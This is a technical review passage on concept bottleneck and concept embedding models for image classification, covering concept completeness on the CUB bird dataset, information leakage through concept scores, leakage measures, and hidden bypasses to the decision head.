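With the 60:40 birds, the concepts fully determine the output of a strict model that always answers A, but they don't determine the species. Conversely, "striped chest" might distinguish two species perfectly while a model tells them apart by the water in the background, so the concepts determine the species but not the model's answer.

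Feng and colleagues also point out that the score measures whether concepts are sufficient, not whether they are necessary. Belonging to the cat family is necessary for being a Persian cat but not sufficient, since the animal could be a cheetah. Because the score does not test necessity, a complete list can contain concepts the decision does not need.

The remaining property, that a few concepts account for most of the output, is better called compactness. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) builds CBMs that use their concepts in a fixed order and can stop early. On three of its six image datasets, at most 27 concepts were enough to reach 90% of the model's full accuracy. The model needed only two concepts to be more than 90% confident that one photograph showed a gorilla, but for a polar bear it needed five to pass 50% and fourteen to reach 95%. On a skin lesion dataset, it needed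 135 concepts for 90% of its full accuracy and more than twice as many for 98%. A short list of concepts that explains most decisions may therefore omit concepts that the hard cases require.

### How far CUB's concepts go

Researchers disagree about whether CUB's 112 concepts are complete. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) treats them as complete because they predict the species perfectly, while Saralajew and colleagues call CUB an incomplete setting. The difference comes from the labels. With class-level labels, each species has its own combination of concept values, so the set is complete by construction, even if a photograph doesn't show enough of the bird for anyone to work out the combination.

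Saralajew and colleagues tested the per-image labels instead. They trained three types of classifier to name the species from the recorded answers for all 112 concepts, without any pixels. The best, a neural network with two hidden layers, was right on 37.5% of test photographs, compared with 0.5% for guessing. A linear classifier and a set of decision trees did somewhat worse. Since quite different classifiers had fairly similar accuracy, the labels probably limit accuracy more than the choice of classifier does. Keeping only the answers that workers were most certain about reduced accuracy to about 25%, because it also discarded useful information.

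Published CBMs and CEMs exceed 70% on CUB, but mostly with class-level labels. A fairer comparison is with models that were trained on the same per-image labels and also received the photographs as input. In tests by Saralajew and colleagues, a standard CBM trained this way reached 58.2% and a CEM 67.5%. These results are closer to 37.5% than the published ones, but the gap is still large.

True concepts might still support accuracy above 37.5%. The per-image labels are noisy, and a belly wrongly marked as brown loses the information its true colour would provide. Yes-or-no answers also omit differences of degree, such as how strongly a beak curves, which a model can detect in the photograph. With only about 24 training photographs per species, the classifiers may not have found the best rule. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat the figure as the centre of a "reference band" without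 exact limits.

They also have some evidence that the band is in the right place. A linear classifier using the concept scores from their patch-based model named 43% of species correctly with class-level training and 25% with per-image training. These results support the band only partly, because the small patches also made the concept predictions less accurate. An accuracy of 70% on CUB therefore does not prove that a model uses information beyond its concepts, but the recorded concepts alone do not explain that accuracy.

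### Adding more concepts

Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar advise users to label more concepts when the completeness score is low. This takes a lot of work, because every new concept needs a label on every training example. Someone also has to know which concepts are missing. Espinosa Zarlenga considers incomplete concept lists normal in practice, partly because it is hard to foresee which concepts a future task will need.

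Skirzyński and colleagues note that it is unclear which concepts matter in commonly used datasets and whether the set of concepts is complete. They therefore built a second test with pictures of fictional robots, whose type depends on their body parts through a rule the researcher sets. Because the rule is known, a researcher can withhold a relevant concept and measure how much performance drops, which is impossible without knowing the full set of concepts.

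Language models can propose concepts with much less work. Developers give a model the class names and ask for typical features, and a vision-language model then scores each photograph for each feature. Tapli and colleagues tested lists written by GPT-3. With a standard image network, their CBM reached 82.3% on ImageNet100, against 91.3% for the linear classifier on the same image features. On Places365, which has 365 scene categories, it reached 33.6% against 47.3%. Distillation, which trains the head to match both the linear classifier's outputs and the true labels, narrowed both gaps but did not close them.

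The table compares their distilled models with those of Stammer and colleagues, who discovered concepts inside a network instead of starting from names. Each reference is an opaque classifier that uses the same underlying network.

| Source of concepts | Data | Concept model | Opaque reference | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, standard image network | ImageNet100 | 85.5% | 91.3% | 5.8 |
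| GPT-3, standard image network | Places365 | 35.4% | 47.3% | 11.9 |
| GPT-3, strongest image network | ImageNet100 | 96.1% | 96.6% | 0.4 |
| Discovered, then named | Six image datasets, average | – | – | 0.4 |
| Discovered, then named | News topics (AG News) | 90.4% | 90.5% | 0.2 |

Concept-based models are therefore often, but not always, less accurate than opaque models. Espinosa Zarlenga interprets the accuracy gaps in earlier work on machine-made concepts as a sign that the concepts lack information present in the image. This is possible, but the results of Tapli and colleagues suggest another cause. On ImageNet100 with the standard image network, replacing the vision-language model that scored the concepts cut the gap from 5.7 points to 1.2. A concept list's completeness depends on the concepts' true values, which do not change when a different model scores them, so much of the original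 gap must have come from the scores. Better scores may describe the named concepts more accurately, or they may contain more information that the names do not describe. Tapli and colleagues say that their distilled models still need to be checked for this extra information.

Stammer and colleagues nearly close the gap by reversing the usual order and starting with a large pool of unnamed patterns. These come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses another network's activations so that only a few units are active at a time. They use an opaque classifier as the teacher. In each round, their method finds the inputs where the concept model differs most from the teacher, looks for image regions that only the teacher uses, and adds the pattern that best accounts for the difference. On one dataset, round 11 added a pattern for toothed chains, which improved chainsaw recognition, and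 round 15 added one for small spheres, which helped with golf balls. The final image models had 145 concepts on average.

This method selects patterns because they reproduce the teacher's output and names them only afterwards. It can't find a pattern that the pool lacks. Stammer and colleagues acknowledge that if the teacher relies on a misleading shortcut, the concept model will reproduce it. They recommend that a person check the names, which is feasible for a few dozen concepts but not for thousands. They also found that the model usually needed more concepts to reach the same accuracy when concepts were restricted to discrete values, so some of the useful information lies in how strongly a concept is active. The near-zero gap is good evidence that a small set of numbers can determine most of a network's output, but much weaker evidence that a list of true, named properties determines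 the right answer.

### Strict models and more accurate ones

When the concept list stays incomplete, a developer has to choose between accuracy and a decision that depends only on the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga measured the loss in accuracy on CUB by keeping a random 7 of its 28 concept groups, or 22 concepts. An independently trained CBM, whose head learns only from true concept labels, then named 47.6% of species correctly. A hybrid model, whose head also received 500 unnamed numbers computed from the photograph, reached 73.3%. The two models predicted the 22 concepts almost equally well, with concept AUCs of 0.939 and 0.937, so the difference of nearly 26 points does not come from better concept predictions.

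Espinosa Zarlenga also gave both models true concept values. After several corrections, the hybrid was more accurate than the strict model with all 22 true values. The extra numbers evidently provided information about the species that the concepts lacked.

Marcou and colleagues describe an unconstrained extra pathway as inscrutable and warn that it can weaken the effect of correcting a concept. Their model links the extra numbers statistically to the concepts, so correcting a concept also changes the extra numbers. In other models, the additional information has no separate pathway and reaches the head through the concept scores, which is called leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is acceptable when the concepts are incomplete.

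None of these designs adds information to the true concept values. If those values are identical for A and B, a strict model with perfect concepts can name at most 60 of the 100 birds correctly. A model that reliably names more must be using information beyond those values.

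## What else a concept score can carry

The concept score itself can hold that extra information. Suppose species A and B both have hooked beaks, and a CBM gives "hooked beak" a score of 0.9 on photographs of A and 0.7 on photographs of B. Both scores round to "present", so concept accuracy is perfect, but a head that receives the unrounded scores can learn to predict A from 0.9 and B from 0.7.

Then someone photographs an A in poor light. The encoder's confidence about the beak drops to 0.7, and the head predicts B. The concept prediction is still correct, so a person who checks it against the photograph finds nothing to fix.

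### Two forms of leakage

In the earlier set of eight photographs, four of A and four of B, the true beak value C gives no information about the species, so I(C;Y) is zero. If the score Ĉ is 0.9 for every A and 0.7 for every B, I(Ĉ;Y) is one bit, which is enough to identify the species in every photograph. If one A is badly lit and scores 0.7, three photographs score 0.9 and five score 0.7, and four of those five show a B. The remaining uncertainty about the species is 5/8 × 0.722 = 0.451 bits, so the score still provides 0.549 bits, and the head classifies seven of the eight birds correctly.

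A score leaks information about the decision when I(Ĉᵢ;Y) is greater than I(Cᵢ;Y). It leaks information about another concept when I(Ĉᵢ;Ĉⱼ) is greater than I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ).

The first form can produce the second. All four A birds and two of the four B birds have striped chests. The true beak value provides no information about the chest, but a beak score of 0.9 indicates species A, and so a striped chest. Without the badly lit photograph, the beak score provides 0.311 bits of information about the chest, only because it reveals the species.

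Leakage can occur even when the encoder is well trained. If birds of species B tend to perch with their heads turned away, a well-calibrated encoder will be less certain about their beaks, and its lower scores will carry information about the species.

### Odd and even digits

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) shows experimentally that a score can help with a decision even when its concept is irrelevant. The task was to tell odd from even handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, and the two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers left every 4 and 5 out of the training and test images, so both concepts were absent from every image and a head given their true values could do no better than guess.

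They first trained the encoder without labels for which digits were odd, then trained a head to predict this from the encoder's probabilities. The head was right on 69% of test images, compared with 50% for guessing.

Mahinpei and colleagues explain that the probability given to a concept such as "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". Two such scores together can therefore roughly locate an image relative to others. The "is a 4" score correlated at −0.72 with an image's position along the direction in which the images vary most, and that position alone was enough to tell odd from even 86% of the time.

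Leakage depends little on what the concepts mean. The researchers also tested concepts defined by randomly dividing the space of possible images, which correspond to nothing a person could name. These leaked too, and leakage grew with the number of concepts. A useful score is therefore weak evidence that its concept is relevant. In their example, a "tremor" score that predicts Parkinson's disease well doesn't show that tremors and Parkinson's are associated in the data.

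Margeloiu and colleagues had suggested limiting leakage by training the encoder without reference to the decision. The digit experiment shows that this isn't enough, though joint training can make leakage worse. In a second test, Mahinpei and colleagues generated data with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the right answer was "yes" if at least two were true. The true values of two concepts determine the answer only when they agree, which happens half the time, and a network given those two values reached an AUC of 0.875. A jointly trained CBM with the same two concepts reached 0.999. Each of its two scores predicted the third concept with an AUC of about 0.75, although the three concepts were independent in the data.

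Listing all three concepts reduced the problem, but each score still predicted the other concepts with an AUC above 0.6. Giving the model a spare unlabelled unit for the missing concept did not work reliably, because across repeated runs the unit did not consistently represent that concept and sometimes contained information about the other two.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage by subtracting the information in the true concept from the information in the score. Their concepts-task leakage (CTL) score for concept i is

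CTLᵢ = max(0, I(Ĉᵢ;Y)/H(Y) − I(Cᵢ;Y)/H(Y)).

The interconcept leakage (ICL) score for concepts i and j is

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(Ĉᵢ;Ĉⱼ)/√(H(Ĉᵢ)H(Ĉⱼ)) − I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ)/√(H(Cᵢ)H(Cⱼ))).

Dividing by the entropies keeps both scores between 0 and 1. A negative difference counts as zero, because it indicates a poorly learned concept rather than leakage. A model's overall CTL is the average over its concepts, and its overall ICL is the average over pairs of concepts.

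The beak score has a CTL of 1, or 0.549 if the badly lit A is included. Without that photograph, and if the encoder predicts the chest perfectly as 0 or 1, the ICL for beak and chest is 0.311/√(1 × 0.811), or about 0.35. This counts the true beak's term as zero, because the true beak value never varies and so can't predict anything.

To test the measures, Parisini and colleagues looked for models with the same accuracy. On computer-drawn 3D shapes, two CBMs both had 100% concept and decision accuracy. The only stated difference was λ, the weight on concept errors in training, which was 0.1 for one and 0.01 for the other. They then gave each head the true concept values. One head did as well as a head trained on true values from the start, while the other did 67 percentage points worse. The CBM with the worse head also had higher CTL and ICL.

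Parisini and colleagues repeated this comparison with many models on six variants of artificial data, on CUB and on a set of skin lesion images. The correlation between CTL and the accuracy lost when heads received true values ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, and was 0.72 on CUB. For ICL it ranged from 0.41 to 0.86. An older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, uses small networks trained to predict each true concept from the scores of the others. Its correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. CTL had a higher correlation than the older measure on all eight datasets. Parisini and colleagues write that ICL did too, but in their results the older measure is slightly ahead of ICL on three of the eight.

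CTL and ICL can still miss leakage, because CTL is calculated from single concepts and ICL from pairs. Suppose a model scores an odd number of ten concepts above 0.8 when the species is A and an even number otherwise, but varies the scores at random in every other respect. The species can then be identified from all ten scores together, but not from any one or two of them.

The experiments also point to several causes:

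- **Weak concept training.** Leakage fell as λ rose, but never to zero. Above a λ of roughly 10, models often failed to learn the decision properly.
- **Scores with too much room.** Logits leaked more than probabilities, and a high λ did less to reduce the leakage. Concept embeddings have more room still.
- **Missing concepts.** Removing a large share of the concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.
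- **A head that is too simple.** When the right rule was non-linear and the head was linear, leakage increased in 7 of 9 comparisons, because the encoder did some of the head's work.

Parisini and colleagues illustrate the missing-concept case with a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the model's concepts. In training, the model may learn to encode signs of spread in its score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also change the information about spread.

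### How species information gets into CUB's scores

Saralajew and colleagues traced where the extra information comes from for CUB. They trained a series of encoders on class-level labels, froze them, and fitted a linear classifier to predict the species from the 112 concept scores alone. Its accuracy indicates how much species information the scores contain. The first encoder could use most or all of the image for every score, while the others had to compute each score from one square patch.

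| What each score can draw on | Training | Concept accuracy | Species named from scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | Concepts only | 95.8% | 72% |
| One patch of 33 × 33 pixels | Concepts only | 90.4% | 43% |
| One patch of 17 × 17 pixels | Concepts only | 84.0% | 32% |
| One patch of 9 × 9 pixels | Concepts only | 76.2% | 16% |
| One patch of 33 × 33 pixels | Concepts and species jointly | 70.6% | 55% |

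Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in the first encoder's scores comes from outside any single patch. That is plausible, but leakage doesn't explain the whole fall from 72% to 43%. Concept accuracy also fell by 5.4 points, or about six more errors per photograph, and wrong concepts make a species harder to identify. The patch-based encoders also use a different network. The researchers describe the comparison as evidence about mechanism, not an exact breakdown of causes.

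The joint-training result is easier to interpret. With the patch size fixed, training on the species as well as the concepts raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. Concept AUC also fell, from 0.83 to 0.72, so the choice of rounding threshold doesn't fully explain the loss. Joint training made the concept scores more useful for identifying species, even though they became less accurate measures of the named concepts.

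Another route comes from the arithmetic of the score. A standard CBM summarises the image in one feature vector g and compares it with a direction wᵢ for each concept:

sᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖ ‖g‖ cos θᵢ,

where θᵢ is the angle between the two. The cosine measures how well the image matches the concept. The length ‖g‖ is the same for all 112 concepts, so a longer vector pushes many scores towards their extremes at once without any better match. In a standard CBM, this length had a correlation of 0.575 with the number of concepts whose scores were close to the maximum. Removing the effect of length stopped scores from piling up there, but decision accuracy collapsed, which suggests that the length had been helping to identify the species.

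### Shuffled labels and swapped heads

One way to detect leakage is to make the concept labels uninformative and test whether the model still classifies well. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* does this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by shuffling the concept labels among the training images. Each image keeps its correct class but receives another image's list of concepts, so the concepts are as common and occur together as often as before, but are unrelated to the image. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance.

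With incorrect concept labels on CIFAR-100, where chance is 1%, a hard CBM and the paper's own model both scored 1.0%. A model that represents dependencies between concepts with random logits scored 5.0%. Label-free CBM scored 65.3%, about the same as with correct labels. Its head receives continuous concept activations, which evidently contain enough information to identify the class whatever the labels are. The test required switching off a filter that normally drops poorly learned concepts, because it would have removed all of them.

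Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. A hard model trained on shuffled labels can learn only how common each concept is, so its rounded predictions will be nearly the same for every image. With real labels, the predictions vary from image to image, and their errors can too.

A second test checks whether an encoder and its head share a private code. If one model marks species A and B with concept scores of 0.9 and 0.7, a model trained from a different random start may well use other numbers, and its head would give wrong classes for the first model's scores. In *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) trained the encoder and head jointly in each of five CBMs, then paired each encoder with the heads of the other four. They ran the test on CUB and on drawings of coloured shapes. The drawings have ten concepts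 and five classes, so chance accuracy is 20%.

| Data | Weight on concept errors (λ) | Right decisions, own head | Right decisions, another model's head | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 1 | 70.7% | 70.2% | 95.7% |
| Coloured shapes | 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| Coloured shapes | 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| Coloured shapes | 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

On CUB, swapping heads lowered decision accuracy by half a percentage point, so models with full concept training hardly rely on private codes. On the shapes, models with little concept training still made almost perfect decisions, but only with the head they had trained with. Their concept accuracy had also fallen close to the 50% expected from guessing, so in these cases checking it would have revealed the problem without a swap.

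The swap test can't detect leakage that all the models share. If every encoder gives lower beak scores to a species that tends to look away from the camera, every model's head can learn to use the difference, and swapping heads changes nothing. Class-level labels make such shared patterns likely, because they train all encoders to reproduce the same list of concepts for each species. The CUB result is therefore good evidence against private codes but little evidence about leakage in general.

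Averages over all photographs also hide disagreement between the encoders about individual photographs. For one photograph of a groove-billed ani, a black bird, the five encoders gave "grey legs" scores of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. The model misidentified the bird as a shiny cowbird.

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez tried to discourage private codes by training one encoder with five heads at once and randomly hiding a fifth of the concepts from each head. At λ = 0.1, this raised accuracy after a swap from 26% to 49%, and adding a penalty for relying on unreliable concepts raised it to 51%. At λ = 0.01, accuracy reached only 27% without the penalty and 30% with it. Training the concepts properly raised accuracy after a swap far more than either method.

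### Why hard scores do not always suffice

Rounding turns both 0.9 and 0.7 into 1, so the head can't tell A from B. Havasi and colleagues proposed hard CBMs for this reason. Because hard models often lose accuracy, they also proposed an autoregressive version, which predicts each concept in turn using the ones before it. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports species accuracy on CUB of 67.5% for the soft model, 67.3% for the hard model and 69.2% for the autoregressive model.

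Parisini and colleagues hold that hard CBMs cannot leak, and they measured CTL and ICL values close to zero for them. By "hard" they mean a model that passes only zeros and ones to a head trained on true concept labels, and both conditions matter for preventing leakage.

A rounded concept score carries exactly the information in the true concept if it is always correct, so it can carry more only if it is sometimes wrong. If an encoder wrongly predicts "no hooked beak" for every photograph of species B, a head trained on those predictions can use the error to recognise B. With 200 equally common species and 112 concepts, this error lowers concept accuracy by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. A head trained on true labels can't learn this pattern because its training data doesn't contain the encoder's errors.

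The averaging method that Havasi and colleagues use also lets the size of a concept score affect the answer, even though the head receives only zeros and ones. Suppose a head gives species A a probability of 0.625 when the beak is hooked and 0 when it is not. Averaged over the two possibilities, a score of 0.9 gives A a probability of 0.9 × 0.625 = 0.56, so the answer is A. A score of 0.7 gives 0.44, so the answer is B. Joint training could in principle produce such a head, but the hard model's result on shuffled labels suggests that little information passes this way in practice.

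On CUB, rounding concept scores to 0 or 1 removes less information than one might expect. Saralajew and colleagues fitted their linear classifier to a standard CBM's scores before and after rounding. With per-image training, its accuracy fell from 57% to 52%, still well above the 37.5% achievable with the recorded concepts themselves. With class-level training, it fell only from 69.0% to 68.5%. Identifying one of 200 species takes at most 7.6 bits, and 112 binary scores can carry far more than that.

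Whether the class-level result counts as leakage depends on which labels the scores are compared with. Class-level labels already identify the species completely, so the scores as a set cannot contain too much information about it. But the scores contain much more of that information than labels that record what each photograph shows. Mahinpei and colleagues found something similar on MNIST, where even a modest number of random, meaningless hard concepts captured more about the images than the researchers had expected.

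### Penalising the extra information

Training normally encourages a score to capture its concept but doesn't discourage it from including other information. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that a single concept's representation could encode the entire image and still satisfy the usual training objective. They propose using an information bottleneck, a method from 2000 that keeps the information a task needs and discards the rest. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) also applies this method to concept models.

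Almudévar and colleagues add a third term to the training objective, with a weight γ, that penalises I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ). Zⱼ is the number the model uses to predict concept j and passes to the head. The term is zero when Zⱼ carries no information about the image beyond the true concept value. In practice, the method sets a target of +3 when a yes-or-no concept is present and −3 when it is absent, and penalises the squared distance between the encoder's output and the target. Two birds with hooked beaks therefore have the same target, +3, whatever their species. The method also adds random noise to the output, which blurs small differences.

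They tested this by leaving some known attributes off the concept list and measuring how much Z reduced uncertainty about those attributes, beyond the reduction from the true concepts alone.

| Data | Extra information, standard CBM | Extra information, strongest penalty | Right decisions, standard CBM | Right decisions, strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple objects (MPI3D) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
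| Drawn objects (Shapes3D) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100% | 30.1% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds (CUB) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals (AwA2) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

Concept accuracy fell by at most half a percentage point. Decision accuracy fell on every dataset, and sharply on the first two. Almudévar and colleagues don't consider this a fault, because the concepts listed for those two datasets contain little information about the answer, and the standard CBM had succeeded by using other information. Models that pass on only zeros and ones do about as badly on the same two datasets, at 24% and 30%.

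A small amount of measured leakage can also matter a great deal. With the weakest penalty on Shapes3D, the extra information fell to 2.5%, but the model still made the right decision every time. Either very little information was enough, or the measure missed some of it, because it tracks the colours of the floor and walls rather than the object's shape, which the model has to name.

On CIFAR-10 the penalty removed almost none of the extra information. Almudévar and colleagues say that complete removal is difficult for highly varied images. The encoder's uncertainty may be part of the reason. If an encoder can determine only that a concept is present with probability p, the output that minimises the average squared distance is 3 × (2p − 1). A member of species A whose beak is 90% certain would get 2.4, and a member of species B whose beak is 70% certain would get 1.2, so the two species would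 still receive different values. The extra information disappeared completely only on MPI3D and Shapes3D, where the models predicted every concept correctly, whereas on CIFAR-10 they got about 15% of concepts wrong.

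## What the decision head reads

The head of a standard CBM receives one score per concept, and a user can inspect every score. Many newer models give the head additional inputs, so information can reach it through a bypass, a route that doesn't show in the concept scores. The decision may then depend on something other than the scores, even if they are accurate and free of leakage. A head without a bypass can still combine correct concepts by the wrong rule.

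### Two vectors behind each score

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, set out to recover the accuracy that CBMs lose when their concepts are incomplete. Their concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept by vectors instead of a single number. It works as follows:

1. An image network turns the photograph into a list of features.
2. For each concept, two small layers turn those features into two vectors, one for the concept being present and one for its being absent. Both vectors depend on the photograph.
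3. A scoring function computes a number p between 0 and 1 from the two vectors. This is the concept score that the user sees.
4. The model mixes the vectors in proportion to the score: concept embedding = p × (present vector) + (1 − p) × (absent vector).
5. The head receives the mixed vectors of all the concepts and computes the decision from them, in this case with a single linear layer.

On CUB, each vector has 16 numbers, so the head receives 112 × 16 = 1,792 numbers while the user sees 112.

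As Parisini and colleagues point out, training checks the scores and the decisions but never the vectors themselves.

In a simple example, a photograph of species A and one of species B both show a hooked beak, and each vector has only two numbers. The scoring function uses the first number of the present vector, and the head outputs A if the second number of the mixed vector is positive.

| Photograph | Present vector | Absent vector | Score shown | Mixed vector | Decision |
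|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species A | (2.2, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.90 | (1.98, 1) | A |
| Species B | (2.2, −1) | (0, −1) | 0.90 | (1.98, −1) | B |

The two scores are identical, so they contain no information about the species, yet the head separates the birds every time. Rounding the scores would not change this, because a score of exactly 1 selects the present vector, whose second number still identifies the species.

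Real embeddings show a similar pattern. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues looked up the nearest neighbours of a photograph by its embedding for "white wings" and found birds with the same value for that concept, often of the same type. They count this as a strength because the embedding captures more than its label. Parisini and colleagues found that embeddings for artificial data also grouped by the right answer, whatever training settings they used, and they call this leakage. Both groups describe the same structure, but the display shows none of it, so leakage is the relevant reading for someone who wants to know why the model chose A.

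Stronger concept training doesn't remove leakage. In experiments by Parisini and colleagues, it reduced leakage in CEM's displayed scores but increased the information each vector held about other concepts. A developer who measured leakage only in the scores would have seen an improvement.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed a test of the vectors, the concept alignment score, which groups photographs with similar embeddings and measures how uniform the concept's label is within each group. CEM scored 86.1 out of 100 on CUB, compared with 80.8 for a soft CBM, but an ordinary network trained without concept labels scored 82.1. They suggest this is because many CUB concepts belong only to particular species, so photographs of one species will have the same labels for those concepts anyway. An embedding can therefore score well by encoding the species, which makes the test unsuitable for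 detecting a bypass.

### Unnamed inputs beside the concepts

Other designs, such as the hybrid model mentioned earlier, keep each concept score as a single number and also give the head unnamed numbers. In the CUB experiments of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, the hybrid's head received 112 scores and 1,680 unnamed numbers, which made its input as large as CEM's.

A residual model computes a decision from the concepts and then adds a correction computed from the photograph. Suppose the concepts give species A 2.0 points and species B 1.5, and the correction adds 1.0 to B. The model answers B, although the displayed concepts favour A.

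Espinosa Zarlenga describes such designs as pragmatic responses to incomplete concept lists, and they can raise accuracy. In one test on celebrity faces, combinations of eight attributes defined 256 classes, but the models had labels for only six of the attributes. A soft CBM got 25.1% of decisions right, a hybrid 30.2% and a CEM 30.6%. On CUB, where the class-level concepts are complete, the hybrid did no better than the soft CBM (70.7% against 73.0%), while CEM reached 77.1%. All the models had similar concept accuracy on each dataset, so concept accuracy can't be used to tell which of them has a bypass.

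A hybrid or residual model at least keeps the unnamed information separate from the named concepts, so a developer can measure how much the decision depends on it. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, propose such a measure and a training method that discourages reliance on that information. Their model also lets the developer specify which concepts may affect which classes.

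In their example with pictures of clothing, the concept "tops" connects to the classes T-shirt, pullover and shirt. Once the model has correctly detected a top, its concepts can't narrow the choice any further, so it has to choose among the three using the extra input. How much the model relies on that input can therefore vary greatly from one decision to the next. The same model might tell a shirt from a bag by its concepts and a shirt from a T-shirt entirely by the unnamed numbers in the extra input, and an average over all pictures would hide this difference.

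CEM doesn't allow such a simple separation, because its extra information sits in the same vectors as the concepts.

### Rebuilding the decisions from the scores

Saralajew and colleagues measured CEM's bypass with a separate classifier. If CEM's decisions depend only on the displayed scores, that classifier should be able to reach the same accuracy from those scores. They fitted a probe, the same kind of linear classifier they used in their leakage tests, first to CEM's scores on CUB and then to its vectors.

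| Model and concept labels | Model's own decisions | Probe on scores | Probe on vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 75.0% |
| CEM, per-image | 67.5% | 52.2% | 68.6% |
| Standard CBM, class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | – |
| Standard CBM, per-image | 58.2% | 57.2% | – |

CEM's own decisions beat those rebuilt from its scores by 7.2 percentage points with class-level labels and by 15.3 with per-image labels.

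The gap is unlikely to be merely the result of a weak probe, for instance one that had too few photographs to learn 200 species from. The probe on the vectors used the same method and had many more inputs to fit, yet it came within two points of CEM's own accuracy with class-level labels and slightly exceeded it with per-image labels. A linear probe can evidently learn the species when its input contains the information in usable form.

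A non-linear classifier might still extract more from the scores than the linear probe did, though Saralajew and colleagues have some evidence against this from a different method. They rounded CEM's scores and picked the species whose concept list differed from them in the fewest places. This gave the right species for 70.5% of photographs, close to the linear probe's 69.7%. It agreed with CEM's decision only 79.5% of the time, so for about one photograph in five, CEM chose a different species from the one its displayed concepts matched best.

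Part of CEM's 7.2-point gap with class-level labels may come from training rather than a bypass. The standard CBM's head has no second input, yet its decisions still beat the probe by 3.6 points with the same labels. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because the head was trained together with the encoder, while the probe was trained afterwards. Comparing CEM's two probes avoids this problem, because both were trained afterwards, and leaves a gap of 5.3 points. The evidence for a bypass is much stronger with per-image labels, where the standard CBM's gap is only 1.0 point and CEM's two probes differ by 16.3.

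The gap is probably smaller with class-level labels because scores that match those labels already identify the species, so the vectors add less information.

### Blurring the evidence

A bypass also means the decision can change while the explanation stays the same. Saralajew and colleagues tested this on a CEM with class-level labels, using a variant of Raman and colleagues' masking test. They blurred the part that a concept refers to and recorded the decision as well as the score for 25,994 photograph-concept pairs.

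Blurring the visual evidence for a concept lowered its score by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.017 for blurring a random area and about 0.031 for blurring an unrelated part. But the decision changed in 19.4% of pairs. In those cases, a user who compared the two displays would typically see a different species but almost the same score for the concept whose evidence was blurred.

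A changed decision isn't always a new error, since the original decision may have been wrong. Not every change proves that the decision head bypassed the scores, either. Blurring a wing may also affect the displayed scores for the bird's shape or its other colours, and these may have changed some decisions, but the test tracked only the score of the concept being tested. Together with the probe results, though, the test suggests that CEM's vectors respond to visual evidence that barely affects its scores.

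The researchers ran the same test on their patch-based model. Its decisions come from a linear classifier that receives only the scores, so any change in a decision must come from a change in the scores. Blurring the relevant part lowered its score by 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1 and changed the decision in 29.1% of pairs. The two drops aren't directly comparable because the scales and photographs differ. Even though the scores determine this model's decisions, they can still be poorly grounded. Blurring the bird's head changed 49.4% of decisions and blurring other parts only 13.9%, which is consistent with the model's habit of inferring other parts from the head.

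### A wrong rule over true concepts

Even with every bypass closed, the head can still turn accurate concepts into a wrong decision. Suppose a bird of species A has either a striped chest or a hooked beak but never both, while a bird of species B has both or neither. The two concepts fully determine the species, so the concept list is complete, but a linear head can't represent this exclusive-or rule.

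Such a head computes w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + b, where c₁ and c₂ are the concept values, and answers A if the result is above zero. To get all four combinations right, it would need:

- w₁ + b > 0, for a striped chest alone
- w₂ + b > 0, for a hooked beak alone
- b ≤ 0, for neither
- w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, for both

Adding the first two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and adding the last two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These can't both hold, so the head gets at most three of the four combinations right. If the combinations are equally common, its accuracy can't exceed 75%, even with perfect concepts.

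Ordinary training does worse than that because it minimises a loss that depends on the predicted probabilities. For four equally common combinations, the linear head with the lowest loss gives each species a probability of 50% in every case. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested soft and hard CBMs on an exclusive-or task, both made the right decision about 51% of the time, despite high concept accuracy.

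CEM also had a linear head, but it reached 99.2%. The concept list was complete, so CEM was not making up for a missing concept. If its present and absent vectors had been the same for every input, the mixed vectors would have been a linear function of the scores, and the head would have faced the same limit as the standard CBM's, which made bad decisions from true concepts. The encoder must therefore have already combined the two concepts in the vectors, so CEM's head did not derive its good decisions from the displayed concepts.

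Developers often choose linear heads because a person can read the weights. To measure how much this choice can reduce accuracy, Parisini and colleagues added non-linear terms to the rules of three artificial datasets. Linear heads given the true concepts had made every decision correctly under the original rules, but got 69%, 81% and 86% right under the new ones.

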